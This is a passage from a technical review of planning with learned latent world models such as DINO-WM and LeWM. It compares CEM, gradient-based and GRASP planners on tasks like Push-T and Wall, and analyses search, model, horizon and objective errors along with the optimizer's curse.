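Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current plan, so it stops wherever every small change makes the plan worse. In the two-room task, it stops when the dot is pressed against the wall opposite its goal. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty on Push-T, where the distance to the goal can rise before it falls on a successful trajectory.

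Flat regions cause a different problem. If the planned path on Push-T never touches the block, a small change to the path leaves the block where it was, so the gradient contains almost no information about how to push it.

Long rollouts make the gradients unreliable. In a plan of ten predictor steps, the gradient for the first action contains a product of nine matrices. If each matrix magnifies a disturbance by 1.5, the product magnifies it by about 38. If each matrix halves it, the product shrinks it to 1/512, and gradient descent hardly changes the first action.

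Psenka and colleagues prove a version of this for linear dynamics, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$. Suppose $A^\top$ has a real eigenvalue $\lambda$ larger than 1 in size, and an action can push the state along that eigenvector with strength $\mu$. The largest curvature of the cost over a plan of $T$ steps is then at least

$$2\mu^2|\lambda|^{2(T-1)}.$$

The largest stable step size is inversely proportional to this curvature. With $\lambda = 1.5$, lengthening the plan from five steps to ten raises the curvature bound by a factor of 58, so plain gradient descent may need steps 58 times smaller to avoid diverging in the steep direction, while the distance it must cover in the flat directions stays the same.

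Running the search from many random starts helps against local minima, though not against poor gradients. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) ran Adam from 100 parallel starts on TwoRoom. With LeWM and goals 25 steps away, Adam solved 94.7% of problems, CEM 84.0% and MPPI 70.7%, although Adam used 3,000 rollouts and the others 9,000. With another latent world model, PLDM, CEM was slightly ahead, at 93.3% to Adam's 90.7%. Gradient search can therefore get past a wall with a door when descent from some of the starts leads to the goal.

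With goals 100 steps away, Adam solved only 24.0% of tasks with LeWM, and CEM solved 13.3%. When Sommer and Schilling replaced the embedding distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining, Adam solved 68.0% and CEM 73.0%. Much of the difficulty evidently came from the shape of the cost function, since pressing against the wall doesn't lower a cost that counts the detour through the door.

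### Why gradients scale better with the number of actions

One backward pass computes the slope for every number in the plan, and it takes about as long as a few forward passes, whether the plan has 50 numbers or 5,000. A sampling planner has to estimate the downhill direction from the candidates it draws.

For CEM we can calculate how well this works on a linear slope. Keeping 30 of 300 candidates moves the mean 1.755 widths downhill in the first round. It also moves the mean at random in all the other directions, by about $1/\sqrt{30}$ of a width in each. In a plan of $n$ numbers, the cosine of the angle between the move and the steepest direction is about

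$$\frac{1.755}{\sqrt{1.755^2 + (n-1)/30}}.$$

This is 0.81 for 50 numbers, 0.40 for 500 and 0.13 for 5,000. To keep it at 0.81, the planner would have to increase its number of elites, and so its candidates, in proportion to the plan's length. For the 50-number plans on Wall and TwoRoom, CEM loses little without gradients.

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested planning with many more numbers per action, using first-person videos paired with recordings of the camera wearer's movements. Each action was a change in the position of the pelvis and the angles of 15 joints, 48 numbers in all. CEM scored 128 candidates in each of 10 rounds, and the gradient planner took 50 Adam steps. CEM fell behind the gradient planner at the longest horizon.

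### A false dip that random plans miss

A search that is poor at finding the best plan can still be very good at finding plans that the model is wrong about. In a toy example, a plan has 50 numbers, of which only the first, $x$, affects what happens. The true cost $C(x)$ is 1 at $x = 0$, where the dot is stuck at the wall, and rises to the left of that point. To the right, it rises to 2 at $x = 1$, falls to 0 at $x = 2$, where the dot passes through the door, and then rises again.

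The model handles $x$ correctly but responds to the other 49 numbers when it shouldn't. If $u$ is their average, the predicted cost is

$$\hat c = C(x)\,(1-u)^2.$$

The prediction is right when $u$ is 0, but when $u$ is 1, the model predicts success for any $x$, including for a dot that never leaves the wall.

A planner that draws 9,000 plans from a standard normal distribution and keeps the best one returns a plan that works. About 200 of the plans have an $x$ within 0.2 of the door, and the closest will be almost exactly on it. A plan stuck at the wall would need a $u$ of at least 0.9 to get a predicted cost below 0.01. Since $u$ is the average of 49 random numbers, its standard deviation is only 1/7, so this happens about once in seven billion plans.

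By contrast, when gradient descent runs from one random start, $x$ begins below 1 in 84% of cases, on the wrong side of the hill, and slides to the wall. Meanwhile, the slope pushes the other 49 numbers upward. Each has to shift by only about one starting width for their average to reach 1, at which point the predicted cost is zero but the true cost is still 1. Three hundred starts would produce about 48 plans that go through the door and 252 that don't. The predicted cost is zero for all of them, so the planner has no basis for choosing the 48 that go through the door.

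Few random plans lie in the dip, but the slopes leading into it extend a long way, and gradient descent needs only a slope to follow. CEM can also follow such a slope over many rounds, so sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Learned models do contain such dips. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal, moved each one slightly along the gradient of the model's error, and reached nearby states from which DINO-WM predicted arrival at the goal in a single step with no action. An ordinary planner can't change the embedding directly in this way, because it controls only the actions. *GRASP*, a later conference poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, argues that slopes with respect to actions are more trustworthy, since actions have few dimensions and the training data covers them densely. That argument is weaker for a planner that moves its actions 20 widths from where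 they started.

### The gap between model and simulator

Parthasarathy and colleagues measured the model's prediction error on plans chosen by gradient descent. They executed each plan in the simulator and, at every step, compared the predicted next embedding with the encoding of the actual next image. They did the same for recorded expert trajectories. On Push-T, the original DINO-WM had larger errors on the planned actions than on the expert ones.

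They also compared planners on 50 trajectories in PointMaze, where forces push a ball through a maze. The gap between model and simulator was small for CEM and larger for gradient descent, as expected from the toy surface. But PointMaze is an easy case for CEM. Using the same family of models, Tian and colleagues found that continuing the CEM search lost none of the already solved problems on PointMaze but 52% of them on Wall.

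Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient planning has performed poorly. The search drives the model into states unlike its training data, where errors accumulate, and the cost surface has many poor local minima and flat stretches. They propose a fine-tuning method to address each problem.

*Online world modeling* deals with the unfamiliar states. It takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory, plans between them by gradient descent, executes the plan in the simulator and trains the model on the resulting trajectory. It repeats this as the model changes, so it keeps collecting the states the current planner visits. It needs a simulator, which can be slow. On Wall, simulating 25 steps takes about 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the model.

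*Adversarial world modeling* deals with the rough surface and needs no simulator. During training, it shifts each recorded embedding and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the original next embedding anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_z|\le\epsilon_z,\ |\delta_a|\le\epsilon_a}\big\|\mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big].$$

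The limits apply to each number separately. For small shifts, the worst-case error is roughly the ordinary error plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, so this training penalizes steep slopes. It also teaches the model something slightly false, because changing the action should slightly change the result. Planning gets much worse if the shifts to the embeddings are too large.

The table gives results on 50 problems per task, with replanning up to ten times. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a target position. In Rope and Granular, a robot arm arranges a rope or about a hundred small particles, and the table gives a similarity score out of 100 instead of a success rate. A dash means no result is available.

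| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | — | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | — | 39 | 39 |
| Granular | 74 | — | 79 | 80 |

Online training, which adds the planner's own trajectories to the training data, helped only on PointMaze. But when the system executed a single plan without revising it, online training lowered success on that task from 24% to 14% with Adam and from 90% to 62% with CEM. A likely reason is that the new data corrects the model along the paths the planner took but leaves the surface around them rough, so a gradient search can find another dip nearby. Adversarial training flattens the surface around every recorded step, and it raised Adam's single-plan success on all three tasks tested: from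 54% to 82% on Push-T, from 24% to 70% on PointMaze and from 10% to 34% on Wall.

All these figures come from the simulator, so they measure how well the plans worked in the simulated environment. They don't show that the gradient planner became better than CEM at minimizing the same predicted cost. One reason is that the gradient planner used a different cost, a weighted sum of the distances from every predicted state to the goal. The weight doubled with each step on PointMaze and Wall, and halved on Push-T. With this cost, each action gets a gradient from a nearby predicted state, through a shorter product of derivatives.

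The models differ as well. With the adversarially trained model, CEM solved 92% of Push-T problems, 98% of PointMaze problems and 94% of Wall problems, while Adam solved 92%, 94% and 94% in the same set of experiments. The two planners were therefore about equally good when they used the same model, and the gain over the original model came from training.

The clear advantage of gradient planning is speed. With the adversarial model, it took about a tenth of CEM's time. It used 100 rollouts per search instead of 9,000, but the time saving is smaller than the rollout saving because CEM scores its 300 candidates in parallel and doesn't need a backward pass.

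### GRASP

Psenka and colleagues left the model alone and changed the search. Their planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate embeddings as free variables, which it adjusts along with the actions. The start $s_0$ is the current embedding and the end $s_T$ is the goal, and a penalty discourages jumps that the model says are impossible:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\|\mathrm{pred}(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

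If the penalty is zero, the actions reach the goal in the model. Until then the path can have gaps, so the search can place a state on the far side of the wall and find the actions that lead there later. Each term involves only one predictor step, so the computer can evaluate all the terms in parallel, and no slope passes through a long product. For linear dynamics, Psenka and colleagues prove that the curvature of this penalty stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $T$.

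With free states, a path can settle into a straight line through a barrier, with one impossible jump that no small change improves. GRASP therefore adds random noise to the states, but not to the actions, at every step. Free states also let the search reach the false dips described above directly, because it can adjust an embedding until the model predicts whatever the next step requires.

To prevent this, GRASP uses the slope of each prediction with respect to the action, but not with respect to the state it starts from. Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can ignore the state slopes and still, for every model, have exactly the possible trajectories as its minimizers. Without the state slopes, the path drifts toward wherever the current actions lead, so GRASP adds a second penalty on the distance from every one-step prediction to the goal. In the linear case this produces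 a greedy path, so any detours have to come from the noise and the nonlinearity of real models.

Every 100 steps, GRASP also runs the actions through the model from the start and applies ordinary gradient descent to the final distance. On Push-T with 40 actions, GRASP solved 59.0% of problems with these corrections and 1.6% without them. Restoring the state slopes reduced the success rate from 59.0% to 46.6%, and removing the noise reduced it to 54.8%.

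The next table compares the planners on Push-T over 500 trials at each horizon. Times are medians for successful trials. A plan of 80 actions spans 16 predictor steps and contains 160 numbers.

| Actions in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
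| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 16.0%, 80 s |
| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 10.4%, 59 s |

CEM is best at 40 actions, but even plain gradient descent does better than CEM at 50 or more. At shorter horizons, GRASP does not succeed more often than CEM. On a single-wall version of the two-room task, CEM solved 98% to 100% of problems with 10 to 30 actions, and GRASP solved 92% to 95%.

Psenka and colleagues count a plan as a success if it reaches the goal in the learned model. The table therefore measures how well the planners optimize the predicted cost, and a plan that exploits an error in the model still counts as a success. Model error can't explain the failures either. If some plan reaches the goal in the model, a planner that doesn't find one has fallen short as an optimizer. With 80 actions, the best of these planners failed on about nine problems in ten.

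At 40 actions, ordinary gradient descent with added noise reached 55.8%, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so GRASP's lead at 59.0% may be due to chance. The poster reports larger differences with other models. Using LeWM on Reacher with plans of 75 actions, GRASP succeeded on 70% of problems, gradient descent on 42% and CEM on 38%. On Push-T at the same length, the figures were 46%, 26% and 22%, but there GRASP used CEM for its periodic corrections, so it combined gradient search with sampling.

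## What keeps current plans from being optimal

When a planner fails to reach a goal inside its own model, although some plan would have reached it there, the search is at fault. Most experiments count success in a simulator, where a failure can have other causes. Four kinds of error can make a plan fall short:

- A search error occurs when a plan with a lower predicted cost existed and the planner didn't find it. In the two-room task, a path through the door would have scored better, but no candidate took it.
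- A model error occurs when the predicted result differs from the actual one, as when the model predicts that the dot will pass through the wall.
- A horizon error occurs when the goal lies beyond the steps that the planner imagines. If the goal is 100 actions away and plans cover 25, every candidate stops short and the planner has to choose between unfinished journeys.
- An objective error occurs when the distance to the goal doesn't track progress. A dot pressed against the wall opposite the goal counts as closer than a dot in the doorway.

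Strictly speaking, only search error is weak optimization. A perfect optimizer with the same model, horizon and cost function would still make the errors those three cause, so a planner's failures are not by themselves evidence that its search is weak.

A formula separates the first two errors. Let $\hat a$ be the plan that the search returns and $b$ a better plan, such as a known solution. With $\hat c$ for predicted cost and $c$ for true cost,

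$$c(\hat a) - c(b) = \big[\hat c(\hat a) - \hat c(b)\big] + \big[c(\hat a) - \hat c(\hat a)\big] + \big[\hat c(b) - c(b)\big].$$

If the first bracket is positive, $b$ had a lower predicted cost than the chosen plan and the planner missed it, which is a search error. If it is negative, the chosen plan had the lower predicted cost, so model error must account for the whole shortfall. The second bracket measures how much the model underestimated the cost of the chosen plan, and the third measures how much it overestimated the cost of $b$.

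Horizon and objective errors don't appear in the formula, because they determine whether a low true cost means a good plan. The two are closely related, since a short horizon does harm only when the cost is a poor measure of what remains to be done after the plan. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away, plans cover 25 steps, and the cost is the exact number of steps still needed when the plan ends. The lowest attainable cost is then 75, and only plans that follow a shortest route attain it, so the short horizon does no harm.

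A misleading distance also matters less when the goal is reachable within the planning horizon. If the model is exact, a plan that reaches the goal has a final distance of zero, and no plan can score better. The distance can still lead the search away from that plan, but missing it is then a search error.

### Search error on Push-T and Wall

Zhang and Li measured the effect of search alone by changing only the number of candidates. Their small search scored 320 candidates, 64 in each of five rounds, and the released search scored 9,000. The system then executed one plan of 30 actions without revising it. Zhang and Li also executed each of the last round's candidates, the finalists, from the same starting state. The table gives the results for JEPA-WM over 144 episodes per task.

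| Task | Candidates scored | Executed plan succeeds | At least one finalist succeeds | Top-scored finalist succeeds | Random finalist succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 320 | 12.5% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | 9,000 | 67.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | 320 | 27.1% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| Wall | 9,000 | 73.6% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| PointMaze | 320 | 61.8% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
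| PointMaze | 9,000 | 77.1% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

On Push-T, the larger search raised the success rate from 12.5% to 67.4%. A separate run with 1,920 candidates reached 48.6%. The model, cost function and horizon were the same throughout, so most of the smaller search's failures were due to the search itself.

After the large search, the top-scored finalist succeeded no more often than a random one. The score was useful in earlier rounds, when it guided the search to the region the finalists came from. By the thirtieth round, the finalists were nearly copies of one another, and on Push-T they all succeeded or all failed in 130 of the 144 episodes. In the other 14, the top-scored finalist succeeded 78.6% of the time and a random one 79.1%, so the score did not separate successes from failures even when the finalists' outcomes differed.

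In PointMaze, by contrast, most failures occur because the planner has found a successful plan but chooses another. The small search had a successful finalist in 90.3% of episodes, and the large search raised this by less than two percentage points. Choosing correctly among the small search's finalists would have raised success from about 62% to 90%.

In 45 of the 144 Push-T episodes, no finalist of the large search succeeded. Executing the candidates can't show whether a better-scoring plan existed in those episodes. Jia and colleagues tested for better-scoring plans by scoring a known solution with the planner's own cost, which gives the sign of the first bracket in the formula. They used 96 Push-T episodes from recordings that neither DINO-WM nor JEPA-WM had seen in training. DINO-WM failed in 34, and in 29 of those the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 9,000 candidates.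 The same was true in 23 of JEPA-WM's 28 failures. On Wall, a hand-written route through the door scored better than every candidate in CEM's last round in 19 of DINO-WM's 25 failures.

These are search errors in the strict sense, and they remain at the full released budget. With DINO-WM, they occur in about 30% of all Push-T episodes.

A larger search fixes some of these failures. When Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidates per round, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96, and JEPA-WM's from 68 to 70. Replacing 100 of the first round's random samples with action sequences from similar recordings worked better, raising the totals to 80 and 79 with no additional evaluations. The searches therefore failed largely because their first samples were in the wrong places.

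### Model error and perfect prediction

The same test gave the opposite result on Metaworld, the collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Jia and colleagues built 112 short tasks from expert recordings, each with a solution that fits within the planning horizon. DINO-WM failed 67 of them, and in every failure at least one candidate scored as well as or better than the known solution. The model's predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose true cost was zero, and 0.32 for CEM's choices, so the first bracket is about −0.26. When Jia and colleagues executed CEM's lowest-cost candidates, the true cost of the failed ones was a median of 2.3 times the predicted cost.

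The distance worked well on these tasks when Jia and colleagues computed it from actual outcomes, so the fault lies with the predictor, and a better search would not fix it.

The balance between search errors and model errors depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T tasks and the planner fixed but stored DINO-WM's predictor at 4-bit precision. The share of failures in which the known solution did not outscore the candidates rose from 22% to 91%. A search that looks like the weak point with an accurate model can therefore be almost irrelevant with a poor one.

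Two studies separate model error from objective error by ranking the same candidates twice, once by predicted outcome and once by actual outcome. Zhang and Li did this with the small search's finalists. They measured regret, which is how much worse the top-ranked candidate is than the best one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best and 1 means picking at random. For JEPA-WM on PointMaze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06 when the ranking used actual outcomes, so nearly all the regret came from the predictor. It fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on Wall, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T, which suggests that most of the Push-T regret came from the distance used to rank outcomes.

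Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ranked 300 candidates from the last round of LeWM's search at each of 64 starting positions. When they used actual outcomes instead of predicted ones, the rank correlation between LeWM's distance and the physical error rose from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the correlation stayed near zero, so even a perfect predictor would not have made the distance informative there. They also compared the 30 best candidates under each ranking and found that the two lists shared between 2.6 and 4.1 candidates on average, depending on the task. Two random lists would share three on average.

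The studies disagree about how much of the Push-T problem is due to the predictor. Min and colleagues found that replacing predicted outcomes with actual ones improved the Push-T ranking for all five model families they tested, including DINO-WM. But they judged candidates only by the block's position and angle, whereas Zhang and Li also required the pusher to end in the right place. The two studies also took their candidates from different searches, and one measured the whole ranking while the other measured only the top pick. It is therefore still unclear how much of the error on Push-T comes from the model and how much from the objective.

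Letting the planner search in the real simulator removes model error more directly. *IMWM* did this for LeWM on two tasks, keeping the same encoder, distance and budget of 9,000 candidates. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on the two-room task. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on the two-room task, no candidate reached the goal in either of the two recorded planning rounds.

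With exact predictions, a plan that reaches the goal has a cost of almost zero. Wherever a plan could have reached the goal, these failures were therefore search errors. The Cube result from Min and colleagues suggests why the search failed on that task. If the distance hardly distinguishes good candidates from bad ones, the elites are close to a random sample.

### Goals beyond the imagined steps

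Most of these experiments used goals that a single plan could reach. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied what happens when a single plan can't reach the goal. They used 16 Metaworld tasks and a planner that planned five control steps ahead, with two actions per step, and replanned after every step. The target was a state from an expert's recording, either five or twenty control steps ahead of the robot's current position, and it moved forward as the robot did.

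One experiment replaced the world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. The planner completed 92% of episodes when targets were five steps ahead, but only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. In 165 paired episodes, the planner succeeded only with the nearer target, and in none did it succeed only with the farther one. With the learned model, it completed 40% of episodes at twenty steps, so perfect prediction gave almost no advantage at that distance.

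The comparison does not perfectly isolate the predictor, because the simulator-based planner measured the distance between physical states (the positions of the hand and objects, and the gripper's opening), while the learned model's planner compared embeddings. The comparison still shows that a planner can fail often even without any model error.

Distant targets are difficult because candidate plans get nearly equal scores. After five steps toward a target twenty steps away, a good start and a poor one both end far from it. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the gap between the best and the average score of random candidates, as a fraction of the average. On one task, this gap fell from 0.40 for targets five steps away to 0.03 for targets twenty steps away.

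They also ranked the expert's next actions against 100 random sequences. With the target five steps away, only 0.5% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's, compared with 33% when it was twenty steps away. On a drawer-closing task, 75% of random sequences scored better, so the score ranked bad plans above good ones. When the planner predicted all twenty steps, none of the random sequences beat the expert's on any task.

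Longer imagined rollouts also helped when the planner controlled the robot, and on these tasks they helped more than trying more plans. Given only an image of the finished task, the learned model succeeded in 30% of episodes with a five-step rollout and in 47% with a thirty-step one. To keep computation equal, the thirty-step planner tried 17 candidates per round instead of 100. Restoring the 100 candidates raised success by only another five points.

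The five-step planner succeeded in 76% of episodes when it was given intermediate targets five steps ahead, taken from an expert's recording. A planner working alone would have to generate those targets. Making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it could rank actions reliably. Using ten times as many candidates on three tasks that the planner always failed still produced no success in 60 episodes.

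These searches scored only 300 candidates per decision, or 3,000 in the tenfold version, and a twenty-step plan contains 160 numbers, so search error may still affect the longest plans. With exact predictions and twenty-step plans, the planner solved 55% of episodes on eight of the tasks. It is unclear whether better search or a better measure of progress would have solved the rest.

### Changing only the cost

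If horizon error depends on a poor measure of what remains, a better measure should reduce it without lengthening the horizon. Singh provides the clearest evidence of this. In a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, the planner simulated 25 actions ahead and reached 13 of 50 goals that were 100 steps away. Singh then replaced the cost function but kept the same encoder, predictor, horizon and 9,000 candidates.

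The original cost was unreliable over long distances. For pairs of positions less than 20 units apart, the embeddings were on average 15.9 apart. The average rose to 20.6 for pairs 80 to 100 units apart, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Moving a dot farther from an already distant goal could therefore lower its predicted cost. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot ended farther from the goal than it began.

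Singh tried two replacements. One used a linear formula to recover the dot's position from the embedding, then measured the straight-line distance between positions. The other used a small network, trained on recorded episodes, to estimate how many frames separate two images. The table compares the three costs. Its third column gives the cost for two points on opposite sides of the wall, relative to the cost for two points the same distance apart in one room.

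| Cost | Correlation with spatial distance | Relative cost across the wall | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between recovered positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The learned cost reflects spatial distance less accurately than the recovered positions do, but it accounts for the detour through the door. The planner using it reached 92% of the distant goals even when Singh cut the number of actions allowed from 150 to 50.

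Singh's experiment covers one simple environment, with 50 episodes per condition and one training seed for each of the four sets of weights compared. The result also varied with the weights. With the weights originally released for LeWM, the learned cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, while the recovered positions raised it to 70%. The predictor in those weights is less accurate, and the learned cost is sensitive to errors in predicted embeddings. Using recovered positions requires a task whose state is simple enough to read with a linear formula. Sommer and Schilling replaced the distance in a similar way, also on TwoRoom, and their work independently supports the general effect.

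Other attempts to improve the cost have done less well. For goals only 25 steps away, Singh's learned cost made almost no difference: the planner solved 49 of 50 problems with it and 47 with the original. Zhang and Li trained a similar cost for JEPA-WM on PointMaze. It ranked a fixed set of candidates much better than the original distance did, but when they used it to guide the search, success fell from 33 of 48 episodes to 21. When they used it only to choose among the planner's candidates, success fell to 28, or to 27 with a second version of the cost. Across the two tests of the first version, there were 28 cases where planning failed with the new cost but succeeded with the original. In 25 of them, the plan chosen with the new cost ended closer to the goal when the ball's velocity was counted as well as its position, but the task required only the right position.

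Alrasheed and colleagues likewise found that learned scores did no better than plain distance. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* tested a two-room layout where the door is far away, which makes direct progress toward the goal misleading. Planning with the best single-number cost solved 26.5% of problems, while planning toward intermediate waypoints solved 79% to 93%. A better cost can evidently fix long-distance planning on one version of the task but fail on another.

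In Singh's result, the same search over the same 9,000 candidates succeeded 26% of the time with one objective and 98% of the time with another. Anyone who judged the optimizer by the first figure would have mistaken a badly chosen objective for weak search.

### Success with a smaller search

If many failures are search errors, cutting the search budget should lower success. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, looked for the point at which success starts to fall. They tested 16 combinations of five models and four tasks: Push-T, Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom. For each combination, they ran small and full searches on the same episodes, increasing the small budget step by step. They accepted the first budget that had an estimated probability of at least 95% of lowering success by no more than two percentage points. They then tested that budget on 100 new episodes.

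The accepted budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget and averaged 30%. In 14 of the 16 combinations, success on the new episodes was at most two points below the full search's. The other two, both on Push-T, lost three and six points. With LeWM, the accepted budget was 13% on Cube, 30% on TwoRoom, 50% on Push-T and 80% on Reacher. INTACT, a model whose search starts from a trained network's proposal, needed only a single round of 300 candidates on three of the tasks, which is 3.3% of the full budget.

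The budgets are rough estimates. The procedure could stop after as few as 10 episodes. In one run on Push-T, it stopped after 20, with an estimated 95.6% probability that the smaller search was good enough. When Li and colleagues later used all 100 episodes, the estimate fell to 51%. Two runs with the same model and task but different random seeds accepted budgets of 3,300 and 1,800 candidates.

The smaller searches often chose different actions from the larger ones. With INTACT on Push-T, searches of 8 and 30 rounds each solved 96 of 100 problems, but their first blocks of actions differed in all 100, by a root-mean-square distance of 0.35 per number. Each search also solved two problems that the other failed.

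The search may already have been near its useful ceiling after eight rounds, or the tasks may need little search because many different plans are good enough. On Push-T, a plan counts as successful if the positions are within 20 units of the goal and the block's angle is within 20 degrees. Because success is a yes-or-no measure, further search can keep lowering the predicted cost without changing the result. The different actions are compatible with both interpretations, since the search might have been making real progress between rounds 8 and 30 or merely moving among plans of equal cost. Li and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't establish whether the optimizer had converged.

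INTACT provides the strongest evidence that the tasks are easy. Its network solved 83% of Push-T problems without search, so search was needed only for the rest. On Cube, Reacher and TwoRoom, a single round of 300 candidates solved every test problem. CEM can't refine its samples in one round, so it is unlikely to come close to the lowest possible cost, and the tasks evidently didn't require it to.

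Easy tasks can't explain why the full search still fails on some problems. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues found that in most of these failures, a known solution had a lower predicted cost than anything the full search tried, which suggests that the search had not reached the optimum. Success can still plateau because CEM narrows its samples as it proceeds, so later rounds mostly test small variations on a plan it has already settled on. For the CEM planners, Li and colleagues changed only the number of rounds. Jia and colleagues changed the number of candidates per round and the source of the first candidates, and each change solved additional problems.

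The plateau is therefore a limit of one search procedure on a given model and task. More rounds of CEM often have little practical value, but the resulting plans may still be far from optimal. Li and colleagues did not measure this gap, which would require recording the predicted cost at each budget and comparing it with the cost of a known solution.

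## When more search makes a plan worse

A larger search usually raises a planner's success rate or leaves it unchanged. On some tasks it lowers the rate, even though the predicted cost of the chosen plan keeps falling. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a larger search finds more plans of both kinds.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 300 equally good plans, and the model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is the one whose cost the model underestimates most, by 2.9 standard deviations on average. With 9,000 plans, the average rises to 3.8. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It appears even with very few options. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler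 in which the best-looking of three equal options turns out worse than estimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the option that looks best is then more likely to be the best. In a correction to their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculate that if the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22) and the best-looking option is the best one 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

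More search makes the chosen plan worse on average only if large prediction errors fall on bad plans. If all the plans are equally good, choosing among them does no harm, however misleading the predictions are. If the plans differ and the errors are normal and independent of the true costs, more search still lowers the true cost on average.

Suppose 99% of a planner's candidates resemble the model's training data. Their true costs average 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts them exactly. The other 1% are unfamiliar and all have a true cost of 12, but the model's predictions for them scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows what happens when the planner takes the candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

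| Candidates | Median predicted cost of the choice | Chance that the choice is unfamiliar | Average true cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 300 | 7.1 | 15% | 7.8 |
| 9,000 | 4.7 | 90% | 11.4 |

The predicted cost falls all the way down the table. The true cost falls at first, then rises above 10, which is about the true cost of a random plan.

### Heavy tails and bad plans

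Heavy-tailed errors make the curse worse. With normal errors, going from 300 candidates to 9,000 raises the largest error by only a third. If the chance of an error greater than $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, the same increase in candidates typically makes the largest error 5.5 times as large, so it soon far exceeds any real difference between plans.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that heavy-tailed errors can wipe out the true gain. The same can happen when a selector accepts only options that score above a rising threshold, because a very high score then nearly always comes from one huge error. If the errors' tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. Both threshold results assume that the errors are independent of the true value.

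Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure determines which version holds. How the gap relates to the goal also matters, however. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large gaps coincide with low values of the goal. Optimization then drives the goal's value toward zero, and a lighter tail makes it fall faster.

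How far a latent planner can underestimate a plan's cost depends on the plan's true cost. The predicted cost is a squared distance, which can't be negative, so the model can underestimate by at most the true cost. An underestimate of 20 is possible only for a plan whose true cost is at least 20, so the largest underestimates are all on bad plans.

Testing the model on held-out data may not reveal the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment outcomes that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomized treatments, but the treatment it ranks best is worthless. The model's errors lie where data are sparse, so they hardly affect its average accuracy, but the optimization selects a treatment where those errors occur.

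### What happens after round 11

Tian and colleagues ran CEM with the original DINO-WM release on 148 Wall problems and, after every round, executed the current plan in the simulator from the starting position. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds, the budget set in the release, and to 28% after 60. The true cost rose after round 11 even though the predicted cost kept falling.

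With LeWM, the decline was much smaller. Success on Cube fell from a peak of 68% to 64% after 30 rounds, and success on TwoRoom fell from 80% to 77%. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs to see what the search was selecting. At round 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so more than half of a candidate's apparent advantage was model error.

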